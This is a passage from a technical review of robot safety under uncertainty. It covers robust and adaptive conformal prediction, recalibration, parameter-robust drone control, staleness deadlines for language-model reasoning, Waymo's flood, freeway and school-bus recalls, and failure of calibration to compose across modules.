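### A stricter threshold for a limited shift

If engineers can show that the distance is at most some value $d_{\max}$, they can allow for it in advance with a form of robust conformal prediction that uses the $1-\epsilon+d_{\max}$ quantile of the calibration scores instead of the $1-\epsilon$ quantile. For 400 examples, a 10% error rate and a $d_{\max}$ of 0.05, the threshold moves from the 361st smallest score to the 381st.

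The method works only if the maximum shift, $d_{\max}$, is smaller than the target error rate. Otherwise the formula gives a quantile of 100% or more, and the robot has to ask about everything or treat all space as occupied. Safety-critical tasks need low error rates, so they can tolerate the least shift. With a target error rate of 1%, for example, the shift must be less than 0.01.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, limit how far the distribution of prediction errors can shift for a simulated car among pedestrians. They divide the possible situations into regions and assume that, within a region, the distribution changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The shift inside a region of diameter $\Delta$ is then at most $L\Delta$. Smaller regions lower this limit but leave fewer calibration examples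 in each.

The car succeeded in more than 99.5% of runs. But the assumption of gradual change is least plausible when a collision is most likely. The researchers acknowledge that a pedestrian at an intersection may switch abruptly from yielding to crossing. Setting $L$ high enough to allow for this makes the car more cautious, and if $L\Delta$ reaches the error rate, the regions have to shrink or the guarantee is lost.

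### Thresholds that adapt during the run

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, needs no limit on the shift. After each step, the software checks whether its last prediction set or error bound contained the truth. It then adjusts the error rate that it uses to set the next threshold:

$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \epsilon_t + \gamma\,(\epsilon - e_t),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the user's target, $\epsilon_t$ is the working rate at step $t$, and $e_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The constant $\gamma$ controls the size of the adjustments. With a target of 10% and a $\gamma$ of 0.005, each success raises the working rate by 0.05 percentage points and each miss lowers it by 0.45 points. Nine successes cancel out one miss, so the working rate can settle only if about one step in ten is a miss.

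This leads to a bound that holds for any sequence of events:

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t-\epsilon\right| \le \frac{\max\{\epsilon_1,\,1-\epsilon_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

For 1,000 steps and a starting rate of 10%, the right-hand side is 0.905/5, or 0.181, so up to 28.1% of the steps could be misses. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use a tighter limit on the harmful side:

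$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \le \epsilon+\frac{\epsilon+\gamma}{T\gamma} = 0.10+\frac{0.105}{5}=0.121 .$$

The tighter limit holds because the working rate can't fall much below zero. Once it drops below zero, the error bound becomes infinitely wide and a miss is impossible. Over 1,000 steps, the method can therefore exceed its 100 permitted misses by at most 21.

The bound limits the number of misses but not when they happen. In an extreme case that the bound permits, a car makes ten predictions a second, drives for 90 seconds along an empty road and then spends ten seconds at a busy crossing. On the empty road, all 900 predictions fall within their error margins, which raises the working rate from 10% to 55%. At the crossing, all 100 predictions are misses, which brings the working rate back to 10%. The average miss rate is exactly 10%, as promised, but the margin is too small whenever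 someone is in front of the car. The empty road makes this worse, because the car reaches the crossing with a threshold suited to a 55% error rate.

An adaptive method also needs the true outcome after every step. A car can compare its prediction with where the pedestrian went a moment later, but by then any error has already happened. Wang and colleagues criticise adaptive methods for this delay, which matters most when behaviour changes suddenly. If a language planner chooses the wrong bowl without asking, it may never get this feedback unless someone reports the mistake.

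### Two simulated racing cars

Lin and colleagues compared standard, robust and adaptive thresholds on two simulated cars. One was an F1Tenth, a small racing car that used 21 lidar rays to steer around a square of corridors 1.5 metres wide. The other was a race car on a two-lane track with other vehicles. For each car, a neural network predicted the next five steps. A monitor raised an alarm if, allowing for prediction errors, the car might come too close to a wall or another vehicle.

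The researchers then removed some of the small car's lidar rays or added noise to them, and put more vehicles on the race car's track. The table shows how often the calibrated bound contained the true error (the target was 90%) and the estimated distance between the calibration scores and the new ones.

| Condition | Estimated $d$ | Standard threshold | Robust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, no change | 0.14 | 92% | 41% |
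| Small car, 5 of 21 rays missing | 0.21 | 88% | 37% |
| Small car, strongest noise | 0.24 | 72% | 37% |
| Race car, one other vehicle as in training | 0.16 | 83% | 52% |
| Race car, up to two others | 0.31 | 72% | 43% |
| Race car, up to five others | 0.45 | 64% | 39% |

Coverage was below 90% in 33 of the 36 results across all conditions, including tests in which the researchers retrained the prediction network. The assumptions of both methods had failed. Standard conformal prediction requires exchangeable data, and the robust version allowed for a distance of only 0.08 for the small car and 0.03 for the race car. The estimated distances were larger than these limits even when nobody had changed the conditions, so a robust method's limit may be too small even for data that engineers would call "the same". The race car's calibration sets also had only about ten examples each.

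The standard results agree with the theory, since coverage never fell below 90% by more than the estimated distance. The robust results are harder to explain, because a robust threshold should be at least as high as a standard one from the same calibration scores and so should cover at least as many cases. Here it covered far fewer, even without a deliberate change in conditions. Distribution shift can't explain that difference, so these figures are weak evidence against robust methods in general.

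The adaptive method kept its average coverage within the theoretical limits in every condition, but its warnings were not always useful. With five lidar rays missing, the adaptive monitor warned of only 56% of the occasions when the small car came too close to a wall, no better than the standard monitor. The network predicted the car's path worst at the corners, where driving safely was hardest, and the acceptable average did not reveal those errors.

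Retraining the network on its worst predictions raised the share of dangerous occasions with a warning from 56% to 94%, but the share of warnings that were correct fell from 92% to 76%. On the race track with up to five other vehicles, the adaptive monitor warned of 97% of dangerous occasions, compared with 90% for the standard one, but only 54% of its warnings were correct, compared with 67% of the standard monitor's.

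Lin and colleagues also argue that unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe. They trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart and then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced movements very unlike those in training, yet the controller often kept the pole upright. It handled changes in mass well but tended to do worse under stronger gravity. A robot that stopped whenever its input looked unfamiliar would often stop unnecessarily, so the researchers predict danger directly.

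The monitor has an important advantage over one on a real car because it receives the exact positions of the car, the walls and the other vehicles. Removing lidar rays affected the small car's steering but not the monitor's information about the corridor. On a real car, the monitor might well depend on the same damaged lidar.

### Recalibrating when the robot's behaviour changes

If a new margin changes the robot's behaviour, engineers can collect new data and calibrate again. But the data always comes from the robot using the previous margin, so the recalibrated margin may already be wrong when the robot starts using it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this by changing the margin in rounds and adding an allowance for the effect of each change.

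Let $r_j$ be the margin that a car keeps around a pedestrian's predicted path in round $j$, and $q_j$ the conformal threshold computed from that round's data. The researchers assume that changing the margin by one metre changes the pedestrian's largest deviation by at most $\kappa$ metres. The next margin then has to satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j| .$$

When the threshold is smaller than the current margin, the smallest solution is

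$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

Suppose the car starts with a margin of 2 metres, the data gives a threshold of 0.8 metres and $\kappa$ is 0.3. Recalibration without an allowance would cut the margin to 0.8 metres, which would bring the car closer to pedestrians and perhaps make them react more strongly. The formula gives 1.08 metres instead. The engineers then collect new data with the car driving at that margin and repeat the calculation.

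The researchers tested this with a simulated pedestrian who moved away as the car approached, which the prediction software didn't account for. Their method kept coverage at the 90% target while the margin shrank and settled. With a single calibration at the start, coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating without the allowance also gave almost no coverage in the early rounds, but coverage recovered later. Because the pedestrian moved away from the car, they didn't necessarily get hit when they left the predicted path. In a second simulation, with five other quadcopters trained to avoid collisions, there were no collisions with any method.

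*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to errors in a robot's learned model of its own motion. It begins with an artificial example that shows how badly a single calibration can fail. A robot must stay on one side of an edge, but its software has the controls reversed, so a command meant to move it towards the edge moves it away. During calibration the robot always receives that command, and every run is safe. The calibrated margin then makes the controller more cautious, so it gives commands meant to move the robot away from the edge. Because the controls are reversed, almost every run goes over the edge.

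In their simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the consequences were milder. The target was again 90%.

| Method | Coverage of the model error | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated without an allowance | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated with an allowance | 99.8% | 100% |

The allowance restored coverage to above the target, which suggests the margin was larger than necessary. The other two methods lost their guarantee, but neither led to a collision. Low coverage therefore means engineers can no longer rely on the stated error rate, but it doesn't show how often the robot will crash.

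The guarantee for recalibration depends on $\kappa$, which engineers have to derive from a model or estimate from data. A pedestrian who suddenly decides to cross is a problem here too, because a small change in the car's driving can produce a large change in the pedestrian's behaviour. The researchers prove that the margin converges if $\kappa$ is below one third. In the quadcopter test, the margin converged even though $\kappa$ was 0.6. The pedestrian method also needs a starting margin that is already safe. Engineers can choose a very large one, but then the car may have no route past the pedestrian.

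Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from a safe policy to limit how far a new policy's behaviour may depart from it. They assume that the environment responds to a given action in the same way as before, and they tested the method on tasks such as medical question answering, not on robots.

Recalibration also takes a lot of data. The pedestrian study used 1,000 runs in each of 20 rounds, or 20,000 encounters between the car and the pedestrian. A simulator can produce these easily, but on a real street each one involves a person. Data from the early rounds also becomes outdated as the car's behaviour changes.

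## Wrong maps, physical models and outdated information

Besides its latest camera image, a robot may plan with stored information such as a map, a figure for the mass of its load and a list of things that could go wrong. Any of this stored information can be wrong from the start, even if the robot works in exactly the conditions in which engineers calibrated it. It can also be correct when the robot sets off but out of date a minute later.

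### Probabilities computed inside a model

Suppose a delivery robot's software accounts for two causes of failed trips. A person blocks the robot's path in 1% of trips, and its wheels lose their grip in 0.5%. If the two are independent, the software calculates a success rate of 0.99 × 0.995, or 98.5%. Now suppose repairs close the corridor it uses in one trip out of 20, the map never shows closures, and every trip into a closed corridor fails. The true success rate is 0.95 × 0.985, or 93.6%, so the robot fails about four times as often as calculated. If repairs closed the corridor half the time, the true rate would be 49%, but the software would still calculate 98.5%.

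More generally, let $q$ be the share of trips in which something outside the model happens, and let $P_M$ be the success rate in all other trips, which the model gives correctly. Then

$$(1-q)\,P_M \;\le\; P(\text{success}) \;\le\; (1-q)\,P_M + q .$$

The lower limit applies if every omitted event ruins the trip, and the upper limit if none does. The software can calculate $P_M$ very precisely, but that calculation does not give $q$. A million simulated trips would estimate the 98.5% to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but none of those trips would include a closure.

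Real trips can reveal an omitted hazard only if it occurs during one of them. If a hazard affects one trip in 1,000, there is a 67% chance ($0.999^{400}$) that none of 400 calibration trips includes it. KnowNo's calibration offered less protection, because its scenarios came from prepared lists and a hazard missing from those lists could never appear.

### Planning against a range of physical values

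A controller predicts how a robot will move using equations that contain physical values, such as the robot's mass. Engineers often don't know these values exactly. Vahs and colleagues therefore plan against many possible values at once and narrow them down while the robot runs, a method called parameter-robust control. They tested it on a small drone carrying a load on a cable. The software started with a possible cable length of 30 to 90 centimetres and repeated these steps 30 times a second:

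1. Draw ten possible values from the current estimate.
2. Simulate each candidate movement with all ten values. For a 90% safety target, a movement passes only if none of the ten simulations breaks a safety limit.
3. Prepare two plans, one that follows the course and one that stays as far from danger as possible. If the first fails the check, use the second.
4. Compare the measured motion with the predictions, and shift the estimate towards the values that fit best.

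As the estimate narrows, the ten simulations become more alike and the drone can use tighter passages.

The researchers first tested the controller in simulation, on a drone whose mass and resistance to rotation could each differ from the standard values by up to 50%.

| Controller | Runs within the safety limits | Tracking error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard values, no learning | 10 of 100 | 0.16 |
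| Full range, no learning | 74 of 100 | 0.41 |
| Range narrowed while running | 100 of 100 | 0.17 |
| True values known | 100 of 100 | 0.15 |

Planning against the full range was much safer than trusting the standard values, but it still failed in a quarter of runs. Vahs and colleagues attribute these failures to the width of the range. The drone could weigh anything from 13.5 to 40.5 grams, and the controller often couldn't find commands that would keep it stable at every possible weight. Assuming a very wide range therefore isn't enough to make a robot safe.

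To narrow the range, the robot has to move in ways that reveal the unknown value. In a second simulation, where a cart had to balance a pole, the final estimates were about 91% accurate, compared with 99.5% for the drone. The researchers suggest that an upright pole reveals little about its mass. Similarly, a wheeled robot may learn little about a slippery floor until it has to brake.

### When the true value is outside the range

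In all of these simulations, the true values lay within the assumed range. When the true values fall outside that range, the controller checks its plans against cases that don't include the real one. Suppose a gripper's software assumes a coefficient of friction between 0.4 and 0.6. A 0.3-kilogram bowl then needs at most 3.7 newtons from each finger, so a grip of 4 newtons passes the check for every value in the range. If the bowl is wet and the true coefficient is 0.2, it needs 7.4 newtons from each finger, so the 4-newton grip lets it slip.

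Learning from the slip may not help. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a value $\theta$ after new data is

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta),$$

so a value that starts with a probability of zero keeps it, whatever the data. With each slip, the software becomes more certain that the coefficient is 0.4, the lowest value it allows. Its estimate narrows around a wrong value, and the gripper still doesn't press hard enough.

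Air from the real drone's propellers damped the swinging of its load, but in one test the software assumed no damping. The load swung less than predicted. A longer cable would also have reduced the swing, so the software overestimated the cable's length, which was really 52 centimetres. The drone then avoided two shortcuts that it could have flown safely.

In another test, the software also estimated the damping, starting from a range of 0 to 0.1. This range limited only the starting values, so later updates could move the estimate outside it, and the estimate settled around 0.15. The length estimate was now somewhat too short, but the true length was still among the values the software treated as possible. The drone took both shortcuts and hit nothing in either test.

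The missing damping happened to make the drone too cautious. If a different omission made the cable seem much shorter than it was, the drone could fly over an obstacle but hit it with its load.

### Following an old plan while a language model thinks

Information can also become outdated while the robot is deciding what to do. Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, studied a simulated robot that uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to interpret corridor signs and delivery requests. When the model answered immediately, it sent the robot into a closed corridor in about a quarter of runs. Letting the model reason first reduced this to about 1%, but the answer could take most of a minute on a computer small enough for a robot.

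While waiting for an answer, the robot could stop, which might make it late, or keep following its old plan. The software had checked that plan against the predicted paths of nearby pedestrians before the robot set off. Those predictions become less reliable the longer the answer takes.

Iqbal's software therefore calculates a deadline, the last moment at which the robot can stop following the old plan and brake without coming too close to anyone. It tries switch times $s$ up to ten seconds ahead, in steps of 0.2 seconds. For each one, it predicts the robot's path, including the braking, and keeps the latest time that passes:

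$$T_{\text{safe}} = \max\{\, s : d_s(\tau) \ge \Delta_s(\tau) \ \text{at every checked time } \tau \text{ while the robot moves} \,\}.$$

Here $d_s(\tau)$ is the predicted gap between the robot and the nearest wall or pedestrian zone, and $\Delta_s(\tau)$ is how far the robot may stray from its predicted path. Each pedestrian zone is a disc that grows with time. A robot that starts too close to a wall only has to avoid getting closer. Conformal prediction uses simulated runs to set the size of the discs and of $\Delta_s$. If the discs and $\Delta_s$ each fail in at most 5% of cases, for instance, both hold in at least 90%.

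The robot brakes at the deadline whether or not the language model has answered, so the safety check doesn't depend on how long the model takes. When an answer arrives, the software marks corridors as open or closed and plans a new route. The robot switches to that route only if it passes the same check before a scheduled moment. Otherwise the old deadline still applies.

Each test mission took place in a building with corridors 3 metres wide, two routes to a goal 25 metres away and four pedestrians who never gave way. Iqbal counted three kinds of loss, each with a target:

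- A close call (at most 3% of missions) is contact with a wall or a pedestrian while the robot is moving, or a gap of less than 10 centimetres.
- A wrong decision (at most 5%) is entering a closed corridor or failing a delivery.
- A late arrival (at most 10%) is finishing after the time limit or not at all.

The guarantee applies to reasoning policies, which set how many tokens, or short pieces of text, the model may write before it answers. Iqbal ran each policy on 1,500 missions. If a policy's true loss rate were equal to the target $\gamma$, the chance of seeing $n$ losses or fewer would be

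$$p = P\big(\text{Binomial}(1500,\gamma)\le n\big).$$

A policy passes if this chance is at most about 0.56% for all three losses. With a 5% target for wrong decisions, a policy can therefore pass only if it makes them in at most about 3.6% of its missions. Iqbal chose seven policies in advance for each task and computer speed. The chance that at least one policy passes despite missing a target is at most 7 × 0.56%, or about 3.9%, so the results hold with at least 95% confidence.

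This guarantee covers more than KnowNo's because it applies to whole missions, including the robot's movements. But it holds only for missions drawn from the same simulator, where the robot always knows how the pedestrians are moving.

Full reasoning also reduced wrong decisions in deliveries from 37% to 2%. No policy had more than two close calls in 1,500 missions, and the robot never hit anything while moving. On a desktop computer with a 256-token limit, driving until the deadline led to 64% fewer late arrivals in the sign missions than stopping to wait.

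The best amount of reasoning depended on the computer. A desktop produced 39 tokens a second, and a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer built for robots, produced 10. Full reasoning met all the targets on both. When the Orin also had to process camera images, its speed fell to 5.9 tokens a second, and full reasoning made too many missions late. Among the policies chosen in advance, only the 256-token limit then met all the targets for tasks involving signs. For deliveries, three policies that adjusted the limit to each request met them, usually allowing 640 tokens.

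The robot had no collisions while moving, but this overstates its safety, because in 23% of missions a pedestrian walked into it after it had stopped. Iqbal counts these contacts separately. The simulated pedestrians made them more likely by never stepping aside, and real people would avoid many of them. But the result shows that standing still in a corridor is safe only if people can see the robot and have room to pass.

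### Simulated results and live results

Most of Iqbal's missions replayed answers that the language model had given earlier, with delays calculated for each computer. Iqbal also ran 600 missions with the model live on the Orin, then replayed the same missions to see what the replay left out. Both versions used a simulated robot and building.

The live missions and their replays agreed well on the three main losses. The live missions had 26 wrong decisions and the replays had 22. At least one version recorded a loss in 32 missions, and the two versions agreed on all three kinds of loss in 24 of these. Six of the eight disagreements arose because the model gave a different answer.

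Contacts with the stopped robot were harder to predict. Of 150 deliveries with no camera load, 19 had such contacts in the replay, about half the 37 in the live version. The live robot stopped more often because the safety check on the Orin rejected two to seven times as many new plans as in the replay. Even the live version couldn't reveal errors in the simulated robot or pedestrians, because both versions used the same ones.

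### Waymo's recalls and its crash rate

Recalls by Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, provide a public record of similar errors on real roads. In these recalls, Waymo formally reports safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo owns the cars, so it can change their software or which roads they use without sending them to a dealer.

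The recalls don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its rate of serious crashes is 95% below that of human drivers. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the company's claim, based on 170 million driverless miles, that it is 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo has an obvious interest in both figures.

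*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. This compares Waymo with its own past, not with human drivers. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, so the rate per mile is more informative than the count. The overall rate can still be low even if a fault appears in one kind of situation.

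### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) adds that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, where crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo car had needed rescue from high water in the city on 4 April, but the filing's chronology does not include that event.

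Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. The car detected the water, unlike smoke that never appears in a planner's input. Waymo left the space for the cause blank and didn't explain in its filing why the car drove on. The software might have underestimated the depth or treated slowing down as enough at any depth.

On the day of the accident, Waymo began using weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It described these measures as an interim remedy while it developed a final one.

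A month later, an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. Waymo said in a statement that these alerts are only one of its sources of weather information (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The company didn't answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. A weather rule can't keep a car away from those floods, so the car would have to recognise the water and stop.

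Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. San Antonio had been without service since late April.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also entered freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, six cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area then drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

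Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A car that doesn't recognise a closure needs better perception or a better map, while one that recognises it and enters anyway needs a different rule for choosing between hazards. The filing doesn't show how many of the seven cars had each fault.

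Waymo stopped freeway driving on 19 May, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made the cars slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also took steps to identify planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that entered one.

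The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers, citing the new recall documents, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV noted the latest incidents had happened after Waymo's corrective measures. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because workers and equipment were present in the zones. Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states.

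Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo described the trigger as "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy. That description does not make clear whether the June software failed on the kinds of closure it was meant to handle or on new ones.

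Events this rare are unlikely to appear in a small calibration set. In May, Waymo reported more than half a million trips a week. At that rate, 11 incidents in 40 days is about one per 260,000 trips, so a random sample of 400 trips would have about a 1 in 650 chance of including one. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, since many trips don't use a freeway.

### School buses and hand signals

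Waymo gave a much clearer cause for its recall of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Its cars had stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing red lights and then driven on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could recognise a school bus and make the car wait, but then wrongly predict what the bus was about to do, treat the car as being in the bus's way, and make it drive on to clear the road.

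Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, but one of its cars passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Requesting help was correct, but KnowNo's guarantee would also not hold if the robot received a wrong answer.

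In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether Waymo's software fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for part of that period, and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation; the first known one, in September 2025, didn't. NHTSA will have to establish whether the later incidents came from the original fault, mistakes by remote assistants or something else.

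A second recall filed on 19 November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision occurred. The car may have stopped acting on the officer's last signal once it lost sight of the officer, although Waymo's brief account doesn't confirm this. Waymo had already finished updating the software on 6 November.

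### Map updates, weather limits and restricted areas

While engineers work on a lasting fix, an operator can limit where and when its cars drive. Waymo's limits required different amounts of information about the hazard:

| Limit | Information needed | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid faster roads when they may flood | Where and when flooding is likely | A car got stuck in Atlanta before any official alert |
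| Avoid planned construction zones | An up-to-date list of closures | More cars entered closed lanes |
| Avoid all freeways | Which roads are freeways | Freeway closures no longer matter, but passengers lose the service |

A weather rule or a map of closures is also a description of the world, and it fails if a storm arrives early or a crew sets out cones that nobody has reported. A ban on all freeways is more reliable because freeways rarely change, but it is also the most restrictive option, since it rules out every freeway trip to avoid a few closed lanes.

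In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that Waymo kept operating after quick fixes for floods, school buses and construction zones, and that each problem returned. He doubts that a company can track every road hazard in real time. The Atlanta flood and the autumn freeway incidents support this criticism. The school-bus case fits it less well, because the first remedy was new software rather than a limit on where the cars could drive, and NHTSA hasn't yet established why incidents continued.

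Under California's ban, Waymo's cars can't return to the state's freeways until the company has shown the DMV that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo doesn't have to predict where the next closure will be.

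## Why calibrated parts do not make a calibrated robot

If every module is calibrated separately, adding up their error rates gives a valid limit on how often the whole robot fails, but that limit is often too high to be useful. Many modules also pass uncertainty estimates to one another, and the combined estimate can be wrong even when each separate one is right.

### Adding up the failure rates

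Suppose a robot has four modules, which detect objects, choose a step, predict how people will move and control the arm. Each fails in at most 5% of tasks. The union bound limits the chance that anything fails to the sum of the separate rates:

$$P(\text{at least one module fails}) \le \epsilon_1+\epsilon_2+\epsilon_3+\epsilon_4 = 4 \times 5\% = 20\% .$$

As with the steps of a long task, the total failure rate depends on how the failures overlap. It is 20% if no two modules ever fail in the same task, 18.5% if the failures are independent and 5% if all four modules always fail together. The bound holds in every case, so engineers can use it without knowing how the failures are related.

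To keep the total error rate at 5%, designers could limit each of the four modules to 1.25%. The robot would then keep larger margins and ask more questions. Designers would also need at least 367 calibration examples for a module, instead of the 90 needed for a 5% limit, to be 99% sure that it meets its target. Each module would still have a 1% chance of an unlucky calibration set, so the chance that at least one of the four has one could be as high as 4%.

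Each module's failure rate must apply to whole tasks and to the conditions the module meets inside the assembled robot. A planner calibrated on correct scene descriptions meets this requirement, because a wrong description already counts as a perception failure. A grasping skill calibrated on bowls in the middle of the counter doesn't meet it if the planner also uses the skill on bowls at the edge. The sum of these rates leaves out failures that belong to no module, such as those caused by a corridor closure missing from the map.

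The bound loosens as the number of terms grows. *CompCPZ* (2026), a method for controlling a robot arm through language, uses this bound to combine separately calibrated motions. If each motion had an error rate of 5%, an instruction that combined six motions would have a guarantee of 70%, and one that combined 20 would have no guarantee.

Some planners estimate a robot's risk of hitting an obstacle by adding up the chances of a collision at many points along its path. This sum can be many times too high, because a robot that has drifted towards an obstacle at one point is usually still close to it at the next, so the sum counts the same collision repeatedly. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, tested this on simulated paths with a true collision probability of about 1%. The sum averaged 22.7%, and treating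 the points as independent gave 20.4%.

Checking the path at more points makes both estimates worse, and the sum eventually passes 100%. A planner with a 1% limit would reject a path that meets that limit, then take a longer route or find no route at all. Janson and colleagues avoided this by simulating the robot's motion along the whole path many times and estimating the collision rate from those runs.

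### Two calibrated estimates and a wrong forecast

The union bound treats each module as either working or failing, but a module often passes another module a number with a margin of error, such as a pedestrian's position to within 60 centimetres. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (Baral, 2026) examines what happens to that margin when the second module uses the number in a calculation.

In the study, a robot has to predict where a moving obstacle will be in three seconds. One module estimates the obstacle's position, with errors that have a standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of 0.30 metres. Another estimates its velocity, with a standard deviation $\sigma_v$ of 0.20 metres per second. Both are calibrated, so their 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. The forecast is the position plus the velocity multiplied by the time $H$. Over three seconds, the velocity error grows into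 a position error with a standard deviation of $s = H\sigma_v$, or 0.60 metres. The variance of the forecast error is then

$$\sigma_p^2 + s^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_p s ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if the modules tend to err in the same direction.

Software that assumes independent errors leaves out the last term. It calculates a variance of 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45, a standard deviation of 0.67 metres and a 95% interval of ±1.31 metres. If the correlation is 0.9, the last term adds 0.324 to the variance, and the standard deviation is 0.88 metres. The 95% interval should then be ±1.72 metres, and the robot's interval of ±1.31 metres contains the obstacle's true position only about 86% of the time. With a correlation of −0.9, ±0.70 metres would be enough, so the robot's interval is far too wide and contains the true position 99.98%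 of the time.

Errors in a pedestrian's estimated position and velocity can easily be positively correlated when both estimates come from the same camera. If the latest image places the pedestrian 20 centimetres too far along their path, they also seem to have moved farther since the previous image, so the velocity estimate is too high.

Baral then simulated a robot crossing the obstacle's path at 1 metre per second. Every 0.2 seconds, the robot made a new forecast and moved only if the predicted risk of collision was below 5%. Otherwise it stopped and waited for the next forecast. Each result comes from 30,000 trials.

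| Correlation | Forecast assumes | Coverage (target 95%) | Collisions per 10,000 trials | Average steps stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Independence | 86.5% | 39.7 | 12.4 |
| 0.9 | True correlation | 95.0% | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.9 | Worst-case correlation | 95.5% | 7.3 | 15.2 |
| −0.9 | Independence | 99.98% | 1.7 | 10.9 |
| −0.9 | True correlation | 95.0% | 164.0 | 6.7 |
| −0.9 | Worst-case correlation | 100% | 0.0 | 14.3 |

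With a correlation of 0.9, assuming independence led to more than four times as many collisions as using the true correlation, while saving the robot about half a second of waiting per trial.

With a correlation of −0.9, the calibrated forecast led to almost 100 times as many collisions as the miscalibrated one. The miscalibrated forecast had a wider interval, which made the robot wait longer than its risk limit required. With the calibrated forecast, the robot went whenever the risk was below 5%, and it collided in 1.6% of trials. To reduce collisions while keeping the calibrated forecast, engineers would have to lower the 5% limit.

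### Why testing the modules separately isn't enough

More thorough tests of each module wouldn't correct the forecast. Suppose two robots have the same modules, but the modules' errors have a correlation of 0.9 in one robot and −0.9 in the other. Tested separately, the modules give identical results in both robots, so any rule based on those results produces the same interval for both. But 95% coverage requires an interval of ±1.72 metres in one robot and ±0.70 metres in the other, so no single interval has 95% coverage in both. Baral proves this for module errors of any distribution, provided that the forecast error depends on how the module errors are related.

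The experiment is much narrower. It has two modules with normally distributed errors, and Baral chose the correlations instead of measuring them on a robot. The simulation also drew new errors at every step, so a bad forecast was often followed by a better one 0.2 seconds later. It doesn't represent lasting errors, such as those from a dirty lens, which can distort every image for minutes. Baral presents the study as a demonstration of the mechanism, and it doesn't estimate how often real robots have this problem.

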